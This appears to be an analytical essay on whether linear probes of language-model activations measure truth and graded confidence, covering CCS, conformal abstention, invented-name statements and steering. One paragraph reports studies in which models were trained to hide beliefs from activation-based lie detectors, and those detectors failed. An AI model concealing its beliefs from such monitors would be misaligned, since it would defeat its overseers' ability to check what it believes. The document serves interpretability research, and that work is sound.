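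A direction that matched the model's credences perfectly could still have a higher loss than a less accurate one. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.99 in its answers to half the questions and 0.6 in its answers to the other half. A probe that reproduced these credences would have an average loss of 0.080. A probe that gave the two statements in every pair scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would have a loss of only 0.010, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish the two halves. Training could also reduce the first probe's loss by making θ longer, which multiplies every position by the same factor. If θ became five times as long, a score of 0.6 would become 0.88. The order of the statements would be unchanged, but the scores would no longer equal the credences.

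### What decisive scores reveal

Training selected the direction partly because it gave decisive scores, and longer training can make those scores more decisive. Decisive scores on the training questions are therefore poor evidence that the model is confident or that it represents truth as all or nothing.

Accurate answers don't require decisive scores either. Farquhar and colleagues recount work by Fry and others (2023), who modified CCS and improved its accuracy even though the new probes' scores clustered around 0.5. Burns and colleagues themselves tried two alternatives that use the difference between the activations in each pair. One takes the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component, and it averaged 70.1 per cent, close to the 71.2 of CCS. The other, bimodal salience search, averaged 70.2 per cent. It looks for a direction that splits the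 pairs into two tight groups, by minimising

(variance on one side of zero + variance on the other side) / total variance

Finding two groups along that direction would be weak evidence against graded confidence, since the method searches for two groups. The top principal component would be a fairer place to look for intermediate cases because it only requires the positions to be spread out. Its high accuracy also suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from pairing the statements, and that the consistency and confidence terms add little.

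A score near 0.5 from a CCS probe is more informative than an extreme one, because CCS training penalizes scores near 0.5. If new coin-flip questions scored close to 0.5 while new factual questions scored close to 0 or 1, that penalty could not explain the difference. But the direction might have nothing to do with coins. Adding questions about a two-headed coin would test this, since they use nearly the same words and should score close to 0 or 1 if the direction does apply to coins.

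The experimenter should also report the two scores in each pair separately. Averaging one score with one minus the other gives 0.5 when both scores are 0.5, but also when both are 0.9 and the probe rates both answers as probably true. Only the first pair could represent a sensible credence in a coin flip.

### The most prominent feature

All of this assumes that CCS has found a direction for truth, which Farquhar and colleagues prove its loss does not guarantee. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could give "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two scores would always add up to 1 and be decisive, so the loss would be zero.

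Another of their proofs shows that, for any probe, replacing p with 1 − p for both versions of any chosen questions leaves the symmetrical loss unchanged. Each affected question keeps its distance from 0.5 but gets the opposite answer. The loss can therefore reward decisive answers whether or not they are correct. These proofs show only that such probes exist mathematically. A linear probe may be unable to produce the same outputs from real activations, and which direction it finds in practice depends on what is prominent in those activations.

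Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla-70B. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50 per cent). From many of its 50 random starting points, CCS instead learned to sort the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic experiment, they inserted a sentence giving a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion of the film, and CCS mostly predicted that opinion.

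In their subtlest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Alice a general attitude but no stated opinion on the question being tested. The solved examples in the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "company". On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The researchers do not claim to have found a representation of a character's beliefs. In the experiment with explicit opinions, the probe may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word Alice had used.

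Subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages does not solve this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes the most salient difference within the pairs, but that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

Salience could also make positions falsely appear to encode graded confidence. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, followed it reliably. If positions moved further out with each repetition, they would look like growing confidence while measuring emphasis. We can't tell from the published accuracies whether this happened. Even if it did, the result would be hard to interpret, because the prompt describes Alice as an expert and her repeated testimony might change the model's credence.

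Newer work suggests the difficulty extends beyond CCS. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. If probes have trouble detecting whether a model believes a claim, their scores are weak evidence of how strongly it believes it.

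### What coherence asks of degrees of belief

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that the trouble with the word "not" also affected CCS. In their later paper, they argue that the method is fragile because many properties other than belief are consistent across a statement and its negation, such as being believed by most Westerners or being true in some possible world other than the actual one.

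The popularity example is a particular problem for the graded reading. If 70 per cent of people accept a claim and 30 per cent accept its negation, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would be graded and add up to 1. But they would measure public opinion, while the model's own credence in the claim might be 0.99 or 0.01.

Herrmann and Levinstein still regard coherence as one of four standards for a belief-like representation, alongside accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the model's output. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, at least approximately. The score for "A or B" should equal the score for A plus the score for B, minus the score for "A and B". For two fair coins tossed independently, the score for at least one head should be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Sentences with the same meaning should also get the same score, so "the cup is to the right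 of the dog" should match "the dog is to the left of the cup".

An experimenter can apply this standard without knowing which statements are true, so they can also use it to test coherence on uncertain claims. For example, the scores for "The Milky Way has an even number of stars" and "The Milky Way has an odd number of stars" should add up to 1, whatever the true number is.

But a probe's scores can be coherent and still arbitrarily certain. For the two coins, a probe could give "the first coin lands heads" a score of 1, "the second coin lands heads" a score of 0, "both" a score of 0 and "at least one" a score of 1. These scores are coherent because they describe one way the tosses could turn out, but they aren't reasonable credences before the toss. Coherence must be combined with the other standards, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that it is too weak to identify belief on its own.

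### Making room for a coherent 50 per cent

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, separate incoherence from indecision. They call a set of scores coherent if some probability distribution could produce all of them. They measure incoherence as the distance from the actual scores q to the closest coherent scores p:

L*(q) = the minimum, over all coherent p, of ℓ(p₁, q₁) + ℓ(p₂, q₂) + …

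Here ℓ measures how far apart two numbers are. With ℓ(p, q) = 2(p − q)², the incoherence of a statement and its negation is (q⁺ + q⁻ − 1)², which is the consistency term in CCS. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are closest to the coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3, and their incoherence is 2(0.1)² + 2(0.1)² = 0.04. The score 0.7 is also the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.4, which Burns and colleagues use as the final answer.

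On this measure, scores of 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails have an incoherence of zero. Hess and Levine say that a 50 per cent belief about a coin can be coherent, and they distinguish it from having no belief. If four paraphrases of "the coin will land heads" all score 0.5, their incoherence is also zero. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average but an incoherence of 1.28. The first set could represent a stable credence, while the second suggests that the model has no settled belief about the coin or that the probe is picking up something else.

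Hess and Levine propose comparing scores across paraphrases, layers and logically related events. This can expose errors that CCS overlooks. Consider six statements saying that a fair die will land on one, on two, and so on up to six, each paired with its negation. Suppose each pair of scores adds up to 1:

| Score for each face | CCS loss per pair | Sum of the six scores | Incoherence of the six scores |
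|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.028 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

CCS has a lower loss when the probe confidently denies all six statements about which face the die will land on, although one of them must be true. Measuring the six statements together reveals the error.

This doesn't completely remove the pressure towards decisive scores. Hess and Levine keep a separate penalty for indecision in their training objective, because they want the probe to extract as much information as possible. One version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.69 for a fair coin and 0.33 for a 0.9 and 0.1 split. A coherent 50 per cent belief would no longer count as inconsistent, but training would still penalise it.

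Even the incoherence term can favour extreme scores. Suppose random noise with standard deviation S shifts the positions of a statement and its negation independently. The logistic function is steepest in the middle, so the same noise changes a score near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. Hess and Levine calculate that the expected incoherence is roughly S²p(1 − p)/2 for a probe with a target credence of p when ℓ is the binary KL divergence. This is 2.8 times as high at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.9. The same approximation gives 2S²p²(1 − p)² for the squared consistency term in CCS, which is 7.7 times as high at 0.5 as at 0.9. Removing the confidence term would therefore not make training neutral about uncertainty.

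It seems better to use the measure of incoherence as a test than to include it in training. An experimenter could fit a direction on clear-cut facts, set the length of θ using statements about dice, and freeze both before scoring statements about coins and playing cards. If "the card is a heart" scored about 0.25, "the card is red" about 0.5 and "the card is not a heart" about 0.75, two tight clusters could not explain the results. The scores could still reflect a calculation of chances prompted by the text, or the credences of a character the model is simulating, so the experimenter would also have to compare the scores with the model's own answers.

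## Statements about invented places, drugs and words

Hess and Levine distinguish a 50 per cent belief from having no belief. A model can have good grounds for a 50 per cent belief that a fair coin will land heads, but it can't have learned whether the city of Staakess is in Marbate, because both names are invented. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studied where statements about invented things fall along truth directions. If position encodes graded confidence, and a lack of information leaves a model undecided, these statements should fall midway between the true and the false ones. Most did not, although the method was poorly suited to finding statements in the middle.

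### True, false and neither

The paper, which the language-processing conference EMNLP accepted for 2026, defines three classes by how much support a statement φ gets from K, the knowledge that the model acquired in training. The statement is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold ζ, and false if P(¬φ | K) reaches a threshold ξ. If both fall short, it is neither. The thresholds can lie anywhere above 0 and up to 1. Here is how some invented levels of support would be classified with both thresholds at 0.8:

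| Statement | Support for | Support against | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.99 | 0.01 | True |
| Paris is in Germany | 0.01 | 0.99 | False |
| This fair coin will land heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| This loaded coin, which favours heads, will land heads | 0.7 | 0.3 | Neither |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The "neither" class therefore combines ignorance with a range of intermediate credences. Under the ordinary laws of probability, support for and support against a statement must add up to 1, so the Staakess row would be impossible. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that existing probes are built on this rule, with little evidence that models follow it.

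A position along one direction is a single number, so it can't separately record the support for a statement and the support against it. If it tracks the difference between the two, statements about the fair coin and Staakess should both fall midway between the true and false statements. If it tracks only the support for a statement, those about Staakess should fall among the false ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, each with ordinary and negated sentences:

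| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Statements (share that are neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | The city of Mâcon is located in France | The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate | 7,252 (24%) |
| Medical Indications | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia | 6,903 (14%) |
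| Word Definitions | Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay | Towner is not a type of a resident | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging | 8,500 (41%) |

To invent names, they recorded how often each short group of letters follows another in real names, then generated new strings using those frequencies. They started with 500 city names. They removed 190 after checking a geographical database, then searched the web for identical or nearly identical names and cut the list to 219. They paired the invented cities with invented countries at random.

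The 16 models date from 2024, have about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven are base models and nine are chat models, including two versions of Llama with extra training on biomedical text.

### How a two-way probe can abstain

A probe trained on true and false statements has no category for "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added conformal prediction, a method that gives each statement a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. The experimenter sets aside some labelled statements and measures how badly each one fits its correct label. A new statement's set includes a label unless the statement fits that label worse than about 90 per cent of the set-aside statements fit their correct labels. If the set contains only one label, the probe assigns it. If it contains both or none, the probe abstains, and the statement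 counts as neither.

Suppose that s is a statement's signed distance from the probe's boundary, and that y is +1 for the label "true" and −1 for "false". The misfit is exp(−y·s), which is large when the statement is far on the wrong side. With n statements set aside, the calculation for each label is

ψ = (1 + number of them with at least this much misfit) / (1 + n)

and the label survives if ψ is above 0.1. On average, the resulting sets include the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time, provided that new statements come from the same distribution as those set aside. Invented statements do not, so the guarantee does not cover them.

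The misfit formula lets the probe abstain only in a band around the boundary. For the two bell curves from earlier, with means at +2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the worst-fitting 10 per cent of statements are those less than 0.72 units onto their correct side. The probe therefore labels statements above +0.72 "true" and those below −0.72 "false", and abstains in between. It would also label a statement at +10 "true", however unusual that position is, because the statement's misfit is tiny.

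The width of this band depends on how well the probe separates true statements from false ones. If the means were at +1.28 and −1.28, exactly 10 per cent of the statements would be on the wrong side, and the band would vanish. If the means were at +0.5 and −0.5, the band would reappear between −0.78 and +0.78, this time because both labels would be kept there.

This makes a low rate of abstention hard to interpret. If a group of invented statements were centred exactly on zero, also with a variance of 1, 53 per cent of them would fall inside the band with the original means. With means at ±1.28, almost none would, even though the group would still be centred midway between the means.

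### Where the invented statements fall

The simplest probe in the study uses the difference of means, adjusted for covariance, and reads the activation at the last token. These are its results on City Locations for four base models and their chat versions:

| Model | Invented: "true" | Invented: "false" | Invented: in the band | True statements in the band | False statements in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
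| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Gemma-7B chat | 32% | 54% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 66% | 27% | 9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 79% | 19% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34% | 55% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B chat | 62% | 24% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 21% | 48% | 30% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B chat | 38% | 59% | 3% | 3% | 2% |

In all eight models, at least 70 per cent of the invented statements fell in the regions for "true" or "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probe confidently misclassifies them and relies on something other than truth. Their plot of the scores for Llama-3-8B also shows most invented statements outside the band.

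"Confidently" is a little strong, since a statement just outside the band gets the same label as one far outside it. The band was also very narrow in two of the chat models. In the other six models, statements about invented things were about two to five times as likely as statements about real things to fall inside the band, so they do tend somewhat towards the middle.

The lopsided results are better evidence against invented statements sitting midway between "true" and "false". A group centred on zero would split evenly, but the true-to-false split was 7 to 66 in Gemma-2-9B and 79 to 19 in its chat version. If position depended only on how well supported a statement is, invented statements would fall on the false side, as most did in the base model but not in the chat model.

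Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested TTPD, a 2024 probe from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. TTPD finds one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence is negated, then combines the projections onto both into a single score. It classified 100 per cent of the invented city statements as false in Gemma-2-9B and 98 per cent of them as true in the chat version. TTPD sometimes abstained instead. On drug statements in Llama3-Med42-8B, one of the biomedical models, for example, it abstained on 87 per cent of the invented statements, compared with 22 per cent of the true and 16 per cent of the false ones.

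A confident "false" might sometimes be the right response, because a model that knows the world's countries could reason that Marbate isn't one of them, so Staakess can't be there. Its credence would then be near 0 in the statement and near 1 in the negation. City Locations contains equal numbers of ordinary and negated invented statements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each statement in the same part of the data as its negation. If every invented test statement was paired with its negation, a 79 per cent share on one side means that at least 58 per cent of the pairs had both members there. But in those pairs, Gemma-7B would have put both statements, such as "Staakess is in Marbate" and "Staakess is not in Marbate", on the false side, and Gemma-2-9B chat would have put both on the true side, so those positions cannot be credences.

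They could still contain credences shifted by some other influence. Combining the two scores as Schouten and colleagues do would cancel a shift common to both, which might put many statements about invented things in the middle. It would also give a statement about Staakess the same value as one about a fair coin.

The models' answers suggest a shift of this kind. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave Gemma-2-9B chat a multiple-choice question about each invented city statement, the model labelled only 6 per cent of them true, while the probe put 79 per cent on the true side. For Qwen-2.5-7B chat, the figures were 2 and 62 per cent. Such answers can change considerably with the wording of the question, but the gaps are large. At least for invented names, the projection poorly predicts these models' answers.

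A small overlap between directions could cause this. Suppose invented names move an activation 20 units along a feature for unfamiliar words, and this feature has a cosine of 0.1 with the truth direction. The activation would then move 2 units along the truth direction, the distance from the midpoint to the centre of the true group in the two-bell example. A probe trained only on real names isn't penalised for this overlap. The sign of the overlap could also differ between a base model and its chat version.

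### A probe with three directions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad responded by building a three-way probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). It uses three linear classifiers, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two.

It also reads every token instead of just the last. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a model need not carry information about truth through to the end of a text. In one of their examples, the two-way probe gave a false statement a score of 0.39 at its full stop, then 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text. A statement's position along the truth direction can therefore move from one side to the other while the claim stays the same.

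Training starts with whole statements because the labels do not show which tokens matter. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, gives each token a provisional score. The method then keeps as positive examples only the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." It treats all other tokens as negative examples and trains a second support vector machine on these revised labels.

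To combine the three classifiers, the probe rescales each output gₖ to zₖ = αₖgₖ + βₖ and calculates

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. Without abstentions, the three-way probe averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on drugs and 0.87 on words. Probes also worked on subjects they weren't trained on, though less well. One trained on words scored 0.90 on cities, and one trained on cities scored 0.62 on drugs.

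Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad base their claim that truth and falsehood are encoded asymmetrically on the directions of these classifiers. If the is-true and is-false directions were exact opposites, the cosine between them would be −1. The measured cosines were less negative, and they were closer to zero for sAwMIL than for a simpler three-way probe trained on last tokens. They also report the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the two directions effectively occupy. A value of 1 would mean that the directions share a single axis, and 2 would mean that they are perpendicular. The effective rank was 1.73 for the simpler probe and 1.93 for sAwMIL.

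This is weaker evidence of asymmetry than it seems, because training each class against the rest tends to produce more than one direction. Suppose that a model encodes truth and falsehood as exact opposites, with true statements centred at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). Put the invented statements at (0, d), midway on the truth axis but shifted along a separate axis for unfamiliar names. With equal groups, subtracting the average of the other two groups from each group's average gives

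is-true = (1.5, −d/2) and is-false = (−1.5, −d/2)

Both directions point away from the invented statements, so they are no longer opposites:

| Shift of the invented statements, d | Cosine between is-true and is-false | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.75 |
| 1.73 | −0.5 | 1.93 |

The effective ranks use the standard entropy-based definition, with both directions scaled to length 1. At d = 1.73, the three groups are equally far apart. Any three equally separated groups would give a cosine of −0.5 under this method, whatever they represented. The probes are support vector machines, so the match with 1.93 may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that such a value is compatible with a perfectly symmetrical truth axis.

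sAwMIL's training probably brings the directions closer together for another reason. Its is-true and is-false classifiers both have to distinguish the end of a claim from earlier words such as "the" and "city". Any feature that marks the end of a claim will therefore contribute to both directions with the same sign. That could explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposed than those of the simpler probe.

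A better test of symmetry would follow true statements as the model's confidence in them falls. If confidence is graded along a single axis, they should move straight towards the false statements. If uncertainty lies along another axis, they should move off to the side. Comparing the three classes can't distinguish these paths because the study doesn't measure confidence within a class.

### Steering the next word

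The study also tested whether the directions affect what the models write. Unlike Marks and Tegmark, who changed activations in completed statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened before the claim was complete. For "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the activation at "in" along a direction and then in the opposite direction. They measured how each push changed the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length:

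effect = (change for "Latvia" after + push − change after − push) − (the same difference for the random ending)

Suppose the positive push raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.3 and the negative push lowers it by 0.2, a total change of 0.5. If the same pushes raise and lower the log probability of the random ending by 0.1 each, its total change is 0.2, and the effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Subtracting the change for the random ending keeps a general disturbance from counting as an effect on truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then divided the absolute size of each effect by the unexplained variation and pooled the results across 48 combinations of model and dataset.

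| Direction | Effect, small push | Effect, large push | Significant cases, large push |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Simpler three-way probe, is-true | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference of means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |

Steering with the sAwMIL direction had the largest effect, but the TTPD direction came close even though it handled invented statements badly. A direction can therefore steer a model without assigning sensible positions to claims the model has no information about.

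The figures also leave out the sign of the effect, so a push towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely would count as much as one that made it more likely. The pushes are comparable across probes only if all the directions θ have the same length, because adding σθ to an activation changes the probe's score by σ|θ|², where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores.

The large push was three times the small one and had a larger effect with every direction. This does not establish graded confidence, because the intervention happens when there is no complete claim for the model to be confident in. The outcome is also the choice of the next word, and a model could become more likely to write "Latvia" without becoming more confident that Riga is there.

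### A score of 0.5

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a score of 0.5 is ambiguous even when the probe's labels are usually correct, because the model may be unsure or the probe may be unable to find the relevant information in the activation. They say these two cases can't be distinguished without calibration.

Calibration alone doesn't distinguish them either. If half the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that scores every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives "Paris is in France" the same score as a guess about the outcome of a coin flip. More realistically, a probe might work well on cities but fail on medicines, and then its middling scores for medicines wouldn't be evidence of how confident the model is about them.

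An experimenter can rule out some of these cases by including statements on the same subject that the model is clearly certain about. If a probe gives extreme scores to well-known medical facts and middling scores to medical claims on which the model's answers vary, a general weakness with medicine cannot explain the difference. The middling scores should also persist when the experimenter fits the probe to other training samples. If a claim gets 0.2 from one fit and 0.8 from another, the average of 0.5 is due to variation between fits.

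*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes with language models' answers to direct questions. In many cases, the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they had a larger share of correct, high-confidence ones. Their mid-scale scores evidently carried some information about how likely an answer was to be correct, which makes it harder to dismiss every score near 0.5 as a failure of the probe.

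### No information and even odds

Even if a model gave both the fair coin and Staakess a score of 0.5, the scores wouldn't show how much information lies behind them, which affects how credence should change with new evidence. If you know that a coin is fair, three heads in a row leave your credence in another head at 0.5. If you know nothing about its bias and begin by treating every bias as equally likely, your credence also starts at 0.5, but it rises to 0.8 after three heads.

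A model could therefore have a graded truth axis and a separate axis for ignorance. A statement about a fair coin would be midway on the truth axis and low on the ignorance axis, while one about Staakess would be high on the ignorance axis and might fall anywhere on the truth axis. The results for invented statements fit both this picture and the two-cluster reading. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need statements in which the model has a known credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the three datasets contain none designed for this purpose.

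The statements about real places and medicines may also include some that the model has no information about. Half of the 1,400 city names were the most populous in the database, and the rest were a random sample of places with at least 30,000 people. Many of the medicines are obscure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that a model may never have encountered Bissau, so "The city of Bissau is in Congo" could be neither true nor false for that model, even though it is factually false. The probes are still trained on the factual labels. Statements about real places for which the model has only weak evidence would be more informative about graded confidence than statements about invented places, if the experimenter first measured the model's confidence in each.

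The three-way probe may succeed on invented statements by detecting unfamiliar words, without using any information about whether the model has support for the claim. Every such statement pairs an invented subject with an invented ending, so odd strings like "Marbate" or "greging" could be enough to identify it. The generated names resemble real ones in their letter sequences, but a model that has learned the names of countries could still recognise that Marbate is not one of them.

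For medicines, the selection process makes the problem worse. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a language-processing program to identify chemical names. They kept real drugs only if the program recognised their names as chemicals, and discarded invented drugs if it did. This reduced the risk that an invented name belonged to a real drug, but it ensured that a program could separate the two groups by name alone.

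Mixing real and invented names, as in "Staakess is in France", could reduce the confound. An is-neither classifier that depended on an odd final word should then fail. Using fictional places that the model has read about could also help. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare such groups by measuring how far a probe's boundary shifts when the definition of truth changes.

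Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements still need validation as stand-ins for facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent on context. Their other statements are limited to simple relations between two things, in English, negated only with "not". They tested no models above about 14 billion parameters, no closed models and no conversations of more than one turn, and their probes could find only linear patterns. For future work, they suggest using texts that reflect human uncertainty, or facts from after a model's training data ends. Later facts, such as an election result, would allow statements with ordinary names. However, the training data may contain good evidence for one candidate, so the experimenter would still have to establish whether the model was ignorant of the result or had a credence of, say, 0.7.

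## Familiar names, unfamiliar names and the length of the vector

A model has no evidence about where Staakess is, and the name doesn't appear in its training text. Fictional places help separate lack of evidence from unfamiliarity with the name. Bikini Bottom, the undersea home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, isn't a real city, but many texts mention it. If position along a truth direction depends on familiarity, a statement about Bikini Bottom should lie closer to well-known facts than a statement about Staakess does. The length of the activation vector could also matter, particularly if famous names produce longer vectors.

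### Fictional places and refitted boundaries

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues added fictional statements to the true, false and invented ones from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. The fictional statements include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry". They call the invented statements synthetic and made a second synthetic set whose names imitate the letter patterns of fictional ones, as in "The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian". They measured familiarity by the probability that models assigned to each statement's object. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false, then fictional, then synthetic ones.

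They then measured how often a change in what counts as true leads to the rejection of real facts:

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before the change and rejected after it) / (true statements accepted before it)

If a classifier accepted 300 true statements before the change and rejects 6 of them afterwards, the rate is 0.02. In the representational test, they retrained the three-way probe with fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true. In the behavioural test, they put 100 of those statements in front of a question about a real fact, and counted both "false" and "neither" as rejections. These are the median behavioural rates across 21 models:

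| Statements treated as true | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, imitating real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, imitating fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, only those true in their stories | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The representational rates were much lower, at under 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words. Synthetic statements often caused at least as many retractions as fictional ones, but with rates this low, small differences can change which type ranks higher.

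Retraction is only indirect evidence about position, because it measures how a refitted boundary moves. In the representational test, retraining changes only the labels, so the activations stay the same. Retraction also counts only scores that cross 0.5, so a true statement that falls from 0.99 to 0.51 isn't counted, while one that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 is.

The retraction rate is also weak evidence of where the fictional and synthetic statements lie. Suppose true statements sat at +2 on a single axis, false ones at −2 and synthetic ones at 0. The original boundary, which separates true statements from all the others, would be near +1. Relabeling the synthetic statements as true would move the boundary to about −1, away from the true statements, so the probe would retract none of them. Retractions must therefore come from something this picture leaves out, such as overlap between the groups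 or the probe tilting into other dimensions to fit the new labels. The synthetic statements could be in the middle even if the rate is low, and a high rate would not establish that they are far away.

The behavioural rates show a clearer effect of familiarity, but they do not measure position along the truth direction. A hundred sentences about places like Eustapor might also lead a model to treat the whole text as unreliable and so doubt the real fact at the end.

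The result that most suggests a graded reading is the kind of true statement that the models and probes retracted. Dies, Maynard and colleagues grouped these statements and used another language model to propose themes. Rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine and nard, were a theme for 15 of the 21 models, and borderline relationships, such as whether canola is an oil, were a theme for 12. A model could easily have middling confidence in such claims. If the statements started out close to the boundary, that would fit a graded axis, but the analysis was exploratory and does not report how far from the boundary they were.

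### Unfamiliar wording

A familiar fact can also come in unfamiliar words. Haller and colleagues kept the facts and changed the wording, and they measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In OLMo, a model family with public training data, perplexity was lower for statements whose word sequences were more common in that data (correlation of −0.69).

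They then calculated how steeply the separation of true from false falls as perplexity rises. A more negative slope means a faster fall. These are some of the slopes for linear probes, on simple statements and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions:

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −3.35 |
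| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −1.20 |

The main text gives −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, apparently because it swaps the figures for the linear and non-linear probes. The slopes are best read as a rough ranking. An ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so these must be scaled differently. A flat slope doesn't necessarily show robustness either, since a probe that starts near chance can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison for this reason.

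Nothing in these results establishes whether the scores drift towards the middle or only become less accurate. As with Vicidomini's comparison, AUROC alone can't settle the question. Here are three ways in which it could fall from 0.96 to 0.76, assuming bell curves centred at +1.24 and −1.24 with a standard deviation of 1 to begin with:

| Change | AUROC | Statements within 0.5 of the middle |
|---|---|---|
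| None | 0.96 | 19% |
| Both centres move in to ±0.5 | 0.76 | 34% |
| The spread grows to 2.48 | 0.76 | 14% |
| 22% of each group moves to the other side | 0.76 | 19% |

Only the first of the three changes moves statements toward the middle. If the spread grows, fewer statements lie in the middle than before. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so the positions before and after are measured along different axes. They also chose the best layer using the original wording, so part of the fall could come from information about truth moving to another layer.

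Two of their other results make it harder to attribute the fall in separation to lost knowledge or to text probability alone. With a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, separation declined about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form (slope −0.67) as on all questions (−0.53). Translation into French or Spanish reduced separation substantially without measurably raising perplexity. A direction fitted on plain English sentences may therefore give odd positions to statements in another form, even if the model has learned the facts and assigns the text fairly high probability. An experimenter would have to keep the original probe and plot its scores to find out whether those positions are closer to the middle.

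### Doubling a vector

Familiarity could also affect position by changing the norm, or length, of the activation vector. If the truth direction in two dimensions is θ = (1, 0), the projection of an activation is its first component.

| Activation | Length | Angle to θ | Projection | Projection divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 53° | 3 | 0.6 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 53° | 6 | 0.6 |
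| (4, 3) | 5 | 37° | 4 | 0.8 |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 127° | −3 | −0.6 |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 127° | −6 | −0.6 |

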